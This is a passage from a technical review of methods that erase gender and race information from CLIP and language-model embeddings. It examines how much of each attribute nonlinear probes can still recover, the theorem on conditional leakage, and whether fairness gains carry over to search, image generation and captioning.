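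Gender is also spread over features that DeBiasLens does not edit. A classifier trained on FairFace embeddings predicted gender with 95.9% accuracy before the edit, 95.2% after it at the usual setting, and 92.7% from the edited reconstruction alone. The classifier was probably linear, in which case a single direction still separated the groups correctly for more than nine faces in ten. An and colleagues argue that no single direction can do this consistently in the reconstruction, because different images activate different features. Guimard and colleagues did not measure whether gender could still be predicted after their edit.

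*Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) looks for a gender direction across the sparse features of Stable Diffusion's text encoder instead of switching off single features. This suits an attribute that is spread across many features.

### How much does the autoencoder itself change?

Decoding never returns exactly the original embedding. Let e be the reconstruction error, x − x̂, before anyone switches off a feature. DeBiasLens then amounts to

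x' = x − α(e + Σ hⱼdⱼ)

where the sum runs over the chosen features and dⱼ is the direction of feature j. The edit therefore subtracts the reconstruction error along with the gender features.

Even a small reconstruction error can matter. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which introduced the design that SEM uses, reports a cosine similarity of 0.99 between embeddings and their reconstructions. By Lian and colleagues' bound, the similarity between a query and a photograph could still change by up to 0.14, and a change of about 0.01 can reorder search results.

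An and colleagues ran a control that helps to separate the two effects. They switched off random features in CLIP's image encoder and compared the skew with the results for the chosen ones, here with α = 1:

| Features switched off | Gender skew | Age skew | Race skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.106 | 0.901 | 0.576 |
| Gender | 0.105 | 0.899 | 0.568 |
| Age | 0.092 | 0.727 | 0.630 |
| Race | 0.113 | 0.878 | 0.435 |

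The age and race features clearly had an effect of their own, but the gender features did no better than random ones. Without any edit, gender skew was 0.188 or 0.219, depending on the table in the paper, so nearly all of the improvement came from passing the images through the autoencoder. At this setting, accuracy on ten easy object classes fell from 99.5% to 59.1%. The searches may have become less precise, since a random ranking of a balanced collection has almost no skew.

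The *SB-Bench* results suggest the same. With α = 1, switching off gender features gave exactly the same accuracies as switching off age features, 87.87% on gender questions and 48.51% on age questions. Unless this is a copying error, the choice of features did not affect accuracy in this test.

Guimard and colleagues ran a similar control for a version of SEM that uses no descriptions of the groups. It takes the median of each feature over ten paraphrases of the query and turns down features with low relevance. These are the skews on FairFace:

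| Edit | Gender, ViT-B/16 | Gender, ViT-L/14 | Race, ViT-B/16 | Race, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.346 | 0.326 | 0.795 | 0.798 |
| Median of raw paraphrase embeddings | 0.325 | 0.262 | 0.669 | 0.626 |
| Median of features, decoded unchanged | 0.243 | 0.288 | 0.659 | 0.573 |
| Median of features, then edited | 0.269 | 0.328 | 0.691 | 0.625 |

Paraphrasing alone accounts for most of the fall in race skew, and the feature edit made all four results slightly worse. The edit did help with classification on ViT-L/14, raising worst-group accuracy from 35.7% to 52.3% on Waterbirds and from 64.0% to 74.5% on CelebA, though the unedited model scored 78.0% on CelebA. Guimard and colleagues did not run the paraphrasing-only control for the version they compare with projection, so we can't tell how much of its advantage comes from editing the features.

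## What can still be recovered after the edit

An attribute can still be recovered after an edit hides it from linear classifiers. A nonlinear classifier may find it in the edited vectors, or the labels that a later classifier assigns may reveal it. In some cases, it may be recoverable only among people with the same task label, such as the nurses in a set of biographies.

### Nonlinear traces

LEACE gives men and women the same average vector, but groups with the same average can still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that after the edit, the men's representations lie at −2 and 2 on a line and the women's at −1 and 1. Both groups average zero, but squaring the numbers separates them, giving 4 for every man and 1 for every woman.

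The problem became widely known through word embeddings. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested embeddings edited with the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues. They took the 5,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards either gender before the edit, and trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them to predict each word's original leaning. The classifier was right for 89% of the other 4,000 words, compared with 98% before the edit. A word such as "nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it still had the same neighbours, many of which had also leaned towards "she".

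Their classifier compared words using a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two vectors. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

A radial basis function (RBF) kernel measures the similarity of two vectors. Its value is 1 when they are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate set by the width parameter σ. A classifier that uses a weighted sum of these similarities can draw curved boundaries. In *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) recovered gender with more than 99% accuracy after linear erasure. They then extended the R-LACE game to kernels. The new edit protected against classifiers that used the same kernel, but not reliably against others.

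### LEOPARD: matching whole distributions

Newer methods try to make the groups' whole distributions equal instead of only their averages. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, measure the remaining difference with the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = (average k between two men) + (average k between two women) − 2 · (average k between a man and a woman)

With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are the same. In the example of men at ±2 and women at ±1, with σ = 1, the average kernel value is 0.50 among men, 0.57 among women and 0.31 between the groups. MMD² is therefore 0.45, even though both groups have mean zero.

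Their method, LEOPARD, looks for a projection that makes this number small:

1. Delete the difference between the group averages with an orthogonal version of LEACE.
2. Choose the number of dimensions to keep, r.
3. Train a matrix U with r columns so that the projected vectors UUᵀx have a small MMD². A penalty keeps the columns close to perpendicular and of length 1.
4. Round UUᵀ to the nearest true projection.

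Saillenfest and Lemberger tested LEOPARD on BERT's 768-dimensional vectors for the web biographies. Keeping 150 dimensions lowered the accuracy of predicting gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. The accuracy of predicting profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. LEOPARD had to delete 618 directions to protect against nonlinear classifiers, whereas LEACE deletes one direction from the same kind of vector.

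A projection may also be a poor choice for some attributes. On tweets labelled by dialect as a stand-in for race, LEOPARD's projection still let race be predicted with 57.2% accuracy and lowered sentiment accuracy by 5.6 points. Two older methods that edit the vectors with neural networks, FaRM and KRaM, reduced race accuracy to 53.7% and lowered sentiment accuracy by only 1.9 points.

### Obliviator and the autoencoder

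Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, also use neural networks. They measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion:

HSIC = (1/n²) · trace(KHLH)

K holds the kernel similarity of every pair of people's vectors, L holds the similarity of those people's attribute labels, such as gender, and H subtracts averages. HSIC is large when people with similar vectors tend to have the same gender. With suitable kernels and unlimited data, it is zero only if the vectors and gender are statistically independent. In that case, no classifier, linear or not, can predict gender from the vectors better than by guessing.

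Obliviator repeats two steps:

1. Train a small network to lower the HSIC between its output and gender while keeping its output dependent on the original vectors. If profession labels are available, keep the output dependent on profession too.
2. Among smooth functions of the output, choose those that vary most with the original vectors and the profession but do not covary with gender. Their values become the input to the next round.

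Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a simpler loss. An encoder turns each vector x into a code z, and a decoder d rebuilds x from the code and the person's gender c. Training minimises

‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, c)

Since the decoder receives gender separately, leaving gender out of the code does not make the reconstruction worse.

Simai and colleagues proved a guarantee for this method in an ideal case. They assume that each vector x is determined by gender and a remainder, that the two are independent, and that different combinations always give different vectors. If the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of gender, the code keeps all of the remainder, so no other gender-free code can hold more information about x. Real training achieves neither perfect reconstruction nor a code that is exactly independent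 of gender. The biographies also violate the assumption that gender and the remainder are independent, because the remainder includes profession, which is related to gender.

These are the results for BERT's vectors of the biographies:

| Eraser | Uses profession labels | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99% | 80% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | No | 56% | 66% |
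| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | No | 54% | 54% |
| Obliviator | No | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator | Yes | about 56% | about 61% |
| Autoencoder | No | about 56% | about 74% |

The autoencoder lowered profession accuracy by about 6 points, and Obliviator lowered it by 19 to 24. LEACE lowered it by one or two points in its own test on biographies, but it protects only against linear classifiers.

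The studies tested the edits with different classifiers. Saillenfest and Lemberger used neural networks from a standard software library, which may be weaker than the five-layer network behind the last three rows. Simai and colleagues trained that network three times on each edited set and kept the highest gender accuracy. They also chose the best of five runs of each eraser, so their figures are somewhat optimistic. When they tried three other kinds of classifier on the autoencoder's code, gender accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 56.8%.

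Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator reduces task accuracy less on the embeddings of more capable language models. The autoencoder's results do not show this pattern. On DeepSeek 7B, which is much larger than BERT, the autoencoder lowered profession accuracy from about 85% to 76%. Gender accuracy was about 57% after the edit.

Nonlinear erasure also made classification fairer. Obliviator cut the equal opportunity gap on the BERT vectors from 15.7 to 4.6 percentage points. LEOPARD with 50 dimensions cut it only from 15.6 to 8.2, although classifiers predicted gender from its edited vectors with accuracy within a percentage point of guessing.

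Steering can make an attribute easier to recover. Simai and colleagues changed the gender expressed in Llama 2's activations, then trained new probes to identify the original gender. The probes scored 78.1% on unedited activations and 99.3% on activations with a fixed steering vector added, probably because the vector pushes men and women in opposite directions and so marks each person's original group. Decoding the autoencoder's code with the other gender instead lowered the score to 63.3%. These edits switch gender rather than remove it, so the result does not apply directly to removal methods such as PAR.

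### Traces in a classifier's labels

After gender is erased from a model's vectors, someone may still be able to infer it from the labels predicted by a classifier trained on the edited vectors. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* studies this for log-linear classifiers, which compute a linear score for each class and turn the scores into probabilities. Under certain assumptions, gender cannot be recovered from the labels when the classifier has two classes, but it sometimes can be when there are more.

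A linear classifier with two classes splits the space with one flat boundary. Anyone who guesses gender from its label must either always give the same answer or guess "man" on one side of the boundary and "woman" on the other. The second strategy is itself a linear gender classifier. So if no linear classifier predicts gender more accurately than a constant guess, guessing from the label can't be more accurate either.

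Suppose the edited vectors lie on a line, with 40% of people at −1, 20% at 0 and 40% at 1. Everyone at 0 is a man and everyone else is a woman. Both groups average zero, so gender is linearly guarded. Always guessing "woman" is right 80% of the time, and no single cut-off does better. For example, guessing "man" for everyone above −0.5 is right only 60% of the time. With three classes, however, a linear classifier can have two boundaries on the line, and these can isolate a region in the middle, such as the one around 0.

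A classifier trained to predict three professions, with the scores −x, 0.5 and x, assigns the first profession at x = −1, the second at x = 0 and the third at x = 1. Although every score is linear, the second label identifies all the men without error, because they are the only people at x = 0.

The two-class guarantee means only that the label does not improve the best guess of gender. The label can still change the odds. If a classifier cuts the same line at −0.5, everyone on the left is a woman, while a third of the people on the right are men. LEACE does not guarantee even that the best guess stays the same, because it equalises averages and a cut-off can still beat guessing, as the earlier example with six people shows. The biographies have 28 professions, which allow far more such combinations than three do.

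### Why two kinds of guardedness conflict

Conditional leakage is information about an attribute that remains among examples with the same task label. He and colleagues proved that when the task and the attribute are associated, no edit can do all of the following:

- guard the attribute linearly across the whole dataset;
- guard it linearly within each task label;
- keep a linear signal for the task.

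The proof is short. Suppose that 70% of the men and 30% of the women in a dataset are doctors, and take any linear score of the edited vectors. If gender is guarded within each occupation, the score has one average for all doctors, g₁, whatever their gender, and one for everyone else, g₀. The overall averages are then

men: 0.7 g₁ + 0.3 g₀

women: 0.3 g₁ + 0.7 g₀

The score's averages for men and women differ by 0.4(g₁ − g₀), where 0.4 is the difference between the shares of doctors in the two groups. Guarding gender across the whole dataset makes the difference in averages zero, so g₁ must equal g₀. The score then has the same average for doctors and non-doctors and carries no linear signal about occupation. The same result holds if the shares differ by some other amount β, unless β is zero.

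A global edit can make a score reveal gender among doctors even if it did not before. Suppose the score averages 10 for doctors and 0 for others, regardless of gender. If 70% of men and 30% of women are doctors, men average 7 and women 3. If other parts of the vectors carry gender, an edit can use them to lower every man's score by 2 and raise every woman's by 2. Both groups now average 5, but male doctors average 8 and female doctors 12, so a linear probe that compares only doctors can detect gender from the score.

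The edit also makes the task harder. A male doctor used to score on average 10 points more than a woman in another job, and now scores only 6 more. A female doctor now scores 14 points more than a man in another job. With equal numbers of men and women, the first kind of pair is more than five times as common as the second, so most of these comparisons become harder.

He and colleagues extended the proof to nonlinear erasers. When gender and occupation are associated, edited vectors that are completely independent of gender but still contain information about occupation must reveal information about gender among people with the same occupation. This can also happen when gender and occupation are not associated. For example, if gender and occupation are two independent coin tosses and the vector records only whether they match, the vector alone carries no information about gender, but anyone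 who also knows the occupation can work out the gender.

In tests on tweets, Obliviator reduced sentiment accuracy more when sentiment was more strongly associated with dialect. When happy and sad tweets contained equal shares of both dialects, lowering the accuracy of predicting race to 55% reduced sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets but 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the skewed sample, which they say distorts the HSIC estimate.

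Simple arithmetic may explain most of the loss. Suppose sentiment is predicted correctly with probability a for both dialects, and the test tweets have the same 80/20 skew. Guessing the dialect from the predicted sentiment then works with probability 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a). To keep this at 55%, a can be at most 58%, which is almost exactly the measured accuracy.

### What the task label reveals by itself

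Some inferences need no embedding. In the example, anyone who learns that a person is a doctor can guess that the person is probably a man. He and colleagues measure such guesses by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen man gets a higher score than a randomly chosen woman, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

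Give every doctor a score of 1 and everyone else 0:

- The man is a doctor and the woman is not in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of pairs, and he scores higher.
- Both or neither are doctors in 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 of pairs. These are ties and contribute 0.21.
- The AUROC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70.

In general, the baseline is 0.5 + |β|/2. If the vectors reveal nothing about gender beyond the occupation, no attack can exceed it, so a higher score proves conditional leakage. A lower score doesn't rule out leakage, because an edit can disrupt comparisons between people in different occupations but leave men and women in the same occupation easy to tell apart. He and colleagues therefore also compute a conditional AUROC, which compares only people with the same task label.

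### Results on 85 pairs of face attributes

He and colleagues tested LEACE on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes. In one of them, the task was to recognise smiling and the attribute to hide was high cheekbones. The association β ranged in size from 0 to 0.68. They used four image encoders, including CLIP, and tested the attacks on people who had not appeared in any training data. These are the ranges of the averages for the four encoders:

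| Attack after LEACE | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.50 |
| Linear attacker, new people | 0.54–0.55 |
| Neural network, new people | 0.86–0.90 |
| Better of the two, given the task label and compared within it | 0.86–0.90 |

LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the conditional leakage. Most of this remaining leakage is nonlinear, which LEACE is not guaranteed to remove, so these figures are strong evidence of nonlinear leakage but not of the conflict in the theorem. The linear leakage is a better test of that conflict. With CLIP, a linear attacker given the task label scored 0.58 on average, and 0.62 on the third of pairs with the strongest association.

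### Chest X-rays and TC-LEACE

The second test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. The tube is a medical attribute rather than a social one, but it is strongly associated with the diagnosis. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

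He and colleagues also tested their own method, TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), which works as follows:

1. Using images labelled for both the task and the attribute, compute the covariance between the vectors and the attribute separately within each task label.
2. Remove the directions of these covariances with the LEACE formula. With two task labels and a binary attribute, there are at most two directions.
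3. Apply the same edit to every new vector. This step requires no labels.

Ordinary LEACE removes one direction that combines the within-label covariances with a component caused by the association between task and attribute. Removing that component hurts task performance because it points along the task signal. TC-LEACE does not target that component.

The results are AUROCs for vectors from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays:

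| Prediction | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the attack on all images scored below the 0.886 baseline. An auditor who made only that comparison would find no leakage, although the tube was still easy to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. LEACE also made treated collapsed lungs harder for a linear classifier to detect than untreated ones, just as it lowered the scores of the male doctors in the example.

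TC-LEACE recovered 76% of the accuracy that the linear classifier had lost, but it did not reduce conditional leakage more than LEACE did. The linear attacker did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, probably because only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, too few to estimate that covariance well. When the researchers fitted TC-LEACE on the same images they released, the linear attacker scored 0.50 and 0.48 within the two diagnoses, compared with 0.56 and 0.53 after LEACE.

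On CelebA, TC-LEACE avoided about two-thirds of the loss in comparisons between groups for the third of pairs with the strongest associations. It made little difference elsewhere, and the planned test over all 85 pairs was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Another defence, which subtracts the average difference between the two groups from every image with a tube, made conditional leakage worse. It raised a neural network's conditional AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944. In the doctor example, this would subtract 4 from every man's score, so male doctors would average 6 and female doctors 10, although both averaged 10 before.

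Hiding an attribute globally is a linear version of closing the demographic parity gap, while hiding it within each task label is closer to closing the equal opportunity gap. This may partly explain why hiding gender across all the biographies often left much of the equal opportunity gap in place.

### SPLINCE and the same limit

SPLINCE is a later name for SPLICE, the edit by Holstege and colleagues that preserved more factual gender than LEACE in Llama models. It protects the task signal by imposing two conditions on the edit matrix P:

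PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy

Σ_xz and Σ_xy are the covariances of the vectors with the attribute and the task label, respectively. The first condition guards the attribute against linear prediction, and the second keeps the linear task signal unchanged. SPLINCE is the matrix that satisfies both conditions while changing the vectors least. No solution exists if the two covariances point along the same line.

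Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, a covariance of (0.5, 0) with gender and a covariance of (0.3, 0.4) with the task. LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂), which reduces the task covariance to (0, 0.4). SPLINCE maps it to (0.75x₂, x₂), which keeps the task covariance at (0.75 × 0.4, 0.4) = (0.3, 0.4) and reduces the gender covariance to zero.

A new linear classifier can learn the same predictions from either result, as with LEACE and the orthogonal projection, if training does not penalise large weights. SPLINCE has an advantage under such a penalty because its output has a larger task signal, which the classifier can use with smaller weights.

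The theorem applies to SPLINCE, which prevents linear classifiers from predicting the attribute across the whole dataset while keeping all of the linear task signal. When the attribute and the task label are associated, the attribute must therefore remain linearly detectable among examples with at least one of the task labels. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found that retrained linear classifiers and attackers scored within 0.009 of their LEACE results when SPLINCE was used instead.

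### What a probe at chance establishes

A probe that scores above chance on new data shows that information remains. For example, a probe still scored 59.3% for gender after Zhao and colleagues removed ten directions from CLIP. A probe that scores at chance is much weaker evidence that the information is gone, and it is no evidence when the probe is scored on the data used to fit LEACE.

For new data, He and colleagues give a rough upper estimate of the AUROC that a linear attacker could reach from sampling error in the group averages alone:

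Φ(√((d − 1) / (2np(1 − p))))

Here d is the number of dimensions, n the number of examples used to fit the eraser, p the share of one group, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. With 768 dimensions and 10,000 examples split evenly, the estimate is 0.65, and with 100,000 examples it is 0.55. A real attacker would do worse, because they would have to estimate the best direction from their own data.

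A nonlinear probe may score at chance because it trained badly, even if the information is still there. When Akbari and colleagues edited the biographies with one larger network instead of Obliviator's repeated steps, neural networks trained to recover gender did no better than guessing, but a kernel classifier was about 80% accurate. After the number of dimensions was reduced, the neural networks did about as well as the kernel classifier. The researchers therefore report the best result from three neural networks and seven kernel classifiers.

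Even several probes can miss a weak dependence. After the autoencoder's edit, three kinds of probe predicted dialect on the tweets labelled for sentiment with accuracy within a point of 63.1%, the score from always guessing the more common dialect. Simai and colleagues then tested for dependence by checking whether HSIC was higher with the real labels than with randomly shuffled ones. They detected dependence in none of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets, but in 10 of 20 samples of 5,000, where chance alone would produce about one.

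If a linear probe scores at chance on held-out data, that kind of probe, trained on that much data, could not recover the attribute across the population tested. This result is useful if later users will train similar linear classifiers on data from similar people. For cases where users might use other methods or know the task label, He and colleagues recommend testing nonlinear attackers within each task label and reporting the label-only baseline alongside the results.

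## Whether the benefits carry over to other tasks, datasets and models

People who edit CLIP usually want to reuse the result. The same encoder may rank photographs in one product and encode prompts for an image generator in another, and a customer may train it further. Few studies test one edit under all of these changes, but enough test one or two to show where the benefits shrink.

### One edit in three tasks

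Zhao and colleagues tested SPD, with five directions removed, on three tasks. They classified occupations on FACET, searched Flickr30K with gender-neutral captions, and generated ten pictures for each of 83 professions, using prompts such as "a photo of a person who works as a nurse".

In the table, ResNet-50 is a version of CLIP with an older type of image network, SDXL is a large version of Stable Diffusion, and CoDi is another image generator. Lower is better throughout, and the ± figures are standard deviations:

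| Measure | Model | No edit | SFID | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification gap, points | ResNet-50 | 11.08 ± 0.90 | 9.63 ± 0.86 | 9.55 ± 0.81 |
| Classification gap, points | ViT-B/32 | 11.60 ± 0.93 | 10.15 ± 0.85 | 9.94 ± 0.76 |
| Classification gap, points | XVLM | 11.72 ± 0.72 | 9.91 ± 0.92 | 9.85 ± 0.84 |
| Search skew | ResNet-50 | 0.188 ± 0.094 | 0.141 ± 0.096 | 0.118 ± 0.083 |
| Search skew | ViT-B/32 | 0.172 ± 0.099 | 0.074 ± 0.062 | 0.070 ± 0.057 |
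| Search skew | XVLM | 0.236 ± 0.143 | 0.203 ± 0.123 | 0.186 ± 0.122 |
| Share of the more common gender | SDXL | 83.3% | 81.6% | 78.7% |
| Share of the more common gender | CoDi | 84.9% | 82.8% | 81.2% |

SPD lowered the classification gap by 14% to 16% and search skew by 21% to 59%. Classification accuracy fell by only 0.4 to 1.4 points, and the share of searches with the right image ranked first changed by between −1.6 and +0.8 points.

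The effect on image generation was much weaker. A perfectly fair generator would average about 62% on this test rather than 50%, because ten random pictures often split 6–4 or 7–3. SDXL started 21 points above that level, and SPD lowered its score by 4.6 points. This means about 38 fewer of the 830 pictures showed the more common gender for their profession.

One likely reason is that a generator has learned its own associations from pictures, so it can still produce engineers who look like most engineers in its training data even if the prompt's embedding no longer suggests a gender. Editing the generator may not solve this. Zhao and colleagues report the time they took to find directions in CoDi's image decoder, so they presumably edited that too, but the share fell by only 3.7 points.

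### Differences smaller than the noise

The figures for SFID and the unedited models are identical to those Jung and colleagues had already published. Zhao and colleagues evidently copied them instead of running the methods side by side, so the comparison has to rely on the standard deviations.

For classification, SPD leads SFID by 0.06 to 0.21 points, which is too little to justify preferring it when the standard deviations are about 0.8. The improvement over no edit is 1.5 to 1.9 points, less than two standard errors on each model if the errors are independent. It is probably real, since all three models improved and the test photographs were the same.

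The search results are noisier still. SFID reduced XVLM's search skew by 91% in a single run by Jung and colleagues, but by only 14% when averaged over ten runs. Some of the single-run scores are also identical to four decimal places across different versions of the method. That would be very unlikely if each score averaged a thousand captions, so the scores may depend on only a handful of queries.

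If a search ignored gender and picked 100 photographs from a set of 1,000, half of them of men, its average skew would still be about 0.07, because an exact 50–50 split is rare. SPD and SFID scored 0.070 and 0.074 on ViT-B/32, so both removed about as much skew as this test can detect. On XVLM, SPD's improvement over no edit was 0.05, which is smaller than its standard error of about 0.06.

Zhao and colleagues give no standard deviation for the share of the more common gender. By a rough calculation, chance moves each score by about one point, so SPD's effect on SDXL is clear, but SFID's 1.7-point reduction could be luck.

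### More directions, less gender, no fairer search

If hiding gender were what made search fairer, removing more directions should keep helping. Zhao and colleagues checked this for search on ResNet-50:

| Directions removed | Search skew | Right image in first place |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.188 | 57.2% |
| 1 | 0.161 | 57.1% |
| 3 | 0.153 | 57.0% |
| 5 | 0.118 | 57.0% |
| 7 | 0.117 | 55.5% |
| 10 | 0.117 | 55.3% |

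Removing more than five directions did not reduce skew further, and accuracy began to drop. In the earlier probe test on ViT-B/32, gender kept getting harder to predict as the number of directions removed rose from five to ten. The two tests used different models and photographs, so they are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the later directions carry gender information that search hardly uses. The choice of five may also make the main search results look slightly better than they should, because this check used the same benchmark.

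### From faces to full-body scenes

FairFace is a dataset of faces, but people use CLIP on all kinds of photographs. Lian and colleagues argue that methods fitted on faces do poorly on full-body pictures with varied backgrounds, and they tested this on FACET, Flickr30K and COCO. On COCO, they measured skew across four combinations of gender and skin tone.

The next table gives their results for ViT-L/14. PromptArray learns extra tokens that it places in front of a query. Recall is the share of searches with the right image in the top five:

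| Method | Labelled data | FACET, average gap | Flickr30K, skew | COCO, skew | Flickr30K, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.9 | 0.203 | 0.134 | 91.0% |
| SFID | Faces | 9.3 | 0.136 | 0.132 | 86.8% |
| FairerCLIP | Faces | 9.2 | 0.122 | 0.102 | 87.9% |
| PromptArray | Faces | – | 0.129 | 0.128 | 87.2% |
| CLIP-clip | Images | – | 0.117 | 0.099 | 87.7% |
| Projection | None | 9.0 | 0.141 | 0.136 | 84.4% |
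| Calibrated projection | None | 9.2 | 0.143 | 0.138 | 85.3% |
| Lian and colleagues' partial edit | None | 8.3 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 90.4% |

The results only partly support the argument. SFID and FairerCLIP made the FACET gap slightly worse, but so did both versions of projection, which use no photographs. On Flickr30K, all three methods fitted on faces cut skew by at least a third, and on COCO, FairerCLIP did almost as well as the best method. A better test would be to fit the same method once on faces and once on full-body pictures, and compare the results.

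The partial edit did well on every measure and barely reduced recall. It is little or no fairer than FairerCLIP and CLIP-clip, so its main benefit is keeping searches accurate. The gap for the worst occupation on FACET fell only from 49.8 to 47.5 points, so much bias remains.

### Why SFID helped in one study and not in another

Jung and colleagues found that SFID narrowed the gap on FACET, but Lian and colleagues found that it did not. The results probably differ because the two papers used different measures. Jung and colleagues, and later Zhao and colleagues, call theirs a demographic parity gap, while Lian and colleagues report an equal opportunity gap.

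An edit that makes a model give men and women a label at more similar rates can widen the gap in how often it misses people who should get that label, because it may miss more members of one group.

But that explanation fails here because the published figures can't be parity gaps. The shares of people assigned to each class must add up to 100% for men and for women, so the gaps over all classes can add up to at most 200 points. Averaged over FACET's 52 classes, that is at most 3.8 points, but the published figures are between 9.5 and 11.7. Jung and colleagues describe their measure in words as a disparity in recall, which is the equal opportunity gap. Their formula and their name for the measure are almost certainly wrong, and both groups measured much the same thing.

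The choice of model explains some of the disagreement. SFID raised the gap slightly on ViT-L/14 but lowered it from 8.8 to 8.2 points on BLIP, another image-text model. But the results also differ on ResNet-50, which both groups tested. Jung and colleagues found that the gap fell from 11.1 to 9.6 points, while Lian and colleagues found that it barely changed, from 9.3 to 9.4.

The choice of occupations is another possible cause. Lian and colleagues dropped every occupation with fewer than 1,000 pictures, which left 18 of the 52. When an occupation has few pictures, chance alone can produce a large gap between men and women. If CLIP recognises half of the members of an occupation regardless of gender, and the test has 200 men and 30 women, the measured gap will still average about 8 points. SFID's benefit may have come mostly from the rarer occupations, or partly from noise in them.

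The two studies also differ on how much SFID reduces performance. On ResNet-50, Jung and colleagues found that SFID lowered FACET accuracy by 0.9 points. Lian and colleagues found that it lowered the average F1 score, which combines recall and precision for each class, by 8.4 points. Six other methods in their comparison lowered the score by 8.5 to 11.4 points, while their own lowered it by 0.6. The seven methods with large losses work very differently, so their similar losses may have a common cause in the experimental set-up.

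Jung and colleagues also tested a harder transfer, fitting SFID on FairFace's seven racial categories and measuring the gap between three skin-tone groups on FACET. The average gap, about 14 points, fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 points on three models. The gap for the worst occupation fell from 44.6 to 32.7 points on ViT-B/32, but by no more than 2.3 points on the other two. They report no standard deviations for this test.

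### When the user asks for a man or a woman

Projection can erase a gender that the user asked for. Lian and colleagues measured how often this happens with Stable Diffusion 2.1, using five prompts such as "a photo of a male dentist". Each prompt named the gender that the unedited model already favoured for the job, because the researchers expected the edits to overcorrect in those cases. Three people checked 100 pictures for each prompt.

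The first column below is the average share of the more common gender over 34 neutral prompts, converted from the distances that Lian and colleagues report. The CLIP score measures how well pictures match prompts that state a gender:

| Edit | More common gender, neutral prompts | Requested gender shown | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 75.4% | 32.8 |
| Projection | 78% | 53.4% | 19.7 |
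| Calibrated projection | 79% | 56.6% | 20.7 |
| SFID | 79% | 67.2% | 22.6 |
| Partial edit | 78% | 74.6% | 24.2 |

Projection and the partial edit balanced gender equally well in pictures from neutral prompts, but with projection, requesting a specific gender had almost no effect. Pictures made with projection matched the requested gender 53.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With the partial edit, only four fewer pictures in 500 matched than with the unedited model.

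Lian and colleagues measured accuracy on unusually hard prompts, the five with the lowest CLIP scores on the unedited model, which is partly why even that model was wrong a quarter of the time. The partial edit also lowered the CLIP score over all 34 gendered prompts by about a quarter, which doesn't show up in a count of men and women. Lian and colleagues did not test requests that go against the stereotype, such as "a female electrical engineer", which an unedited generator is most likely to ignore.

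Jung and colleagues did include such requests by asking for a man and for a woman in each of the 83 professions. SDXL followed instructions much better than the older model and showed the wrong gender in only 2.4% of pictures. Projecting the prompts with the method of Chuang and colleagues raised the error rate to 42.5%. The published averages imply that the errors were also very uneven, with a rate of about 62% for one gender and 23% for the other.

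DeAR, which trains a network to add a correction to each embedding, failed more completely, because SDXL then drew the same gender almost every time, whatever the prompt. A method that works in search can therefore break an image generator. In searches with ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, DeAR changed how often the right image ranked first by less than a percentage point.

SFID and SPD made SDXL draw the requested gender more often. Each reduced the number of wrong pictures from about 39 to 13 or 14 out of 1,660, an error rate of 0.8%. SFID had an advantage because it sets the selected coordinates to values typical of the requested gender, but a version that always used neutral values did nearly as well, with an error rate of 1.0%. Evidently, other coordinates also influence which gender SDXL draws.

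### An edited encoder inside a caption writer

CLIP often serves as the image encoder of a larger system. Jung and colleagues tested SFID in one such system, CLIP-CAP, where the language model GPT-2 writes a caption from CLIP's image embedding. In one of their examples, SFID changed the caption from "A woman in a wetsuit surfing on a wave" to "A person on a surfboard in the water".

A caption counted as wrong if it named a different gender from the one recorded for the photograph. Neutral words such as "person" never counted as wrong, so an edit could do well on this measure just by making captions vaguer. Caption quality was the better of two scores, one against the human caption and one against a neutral version of it, so that neutral wording would not be penalized.

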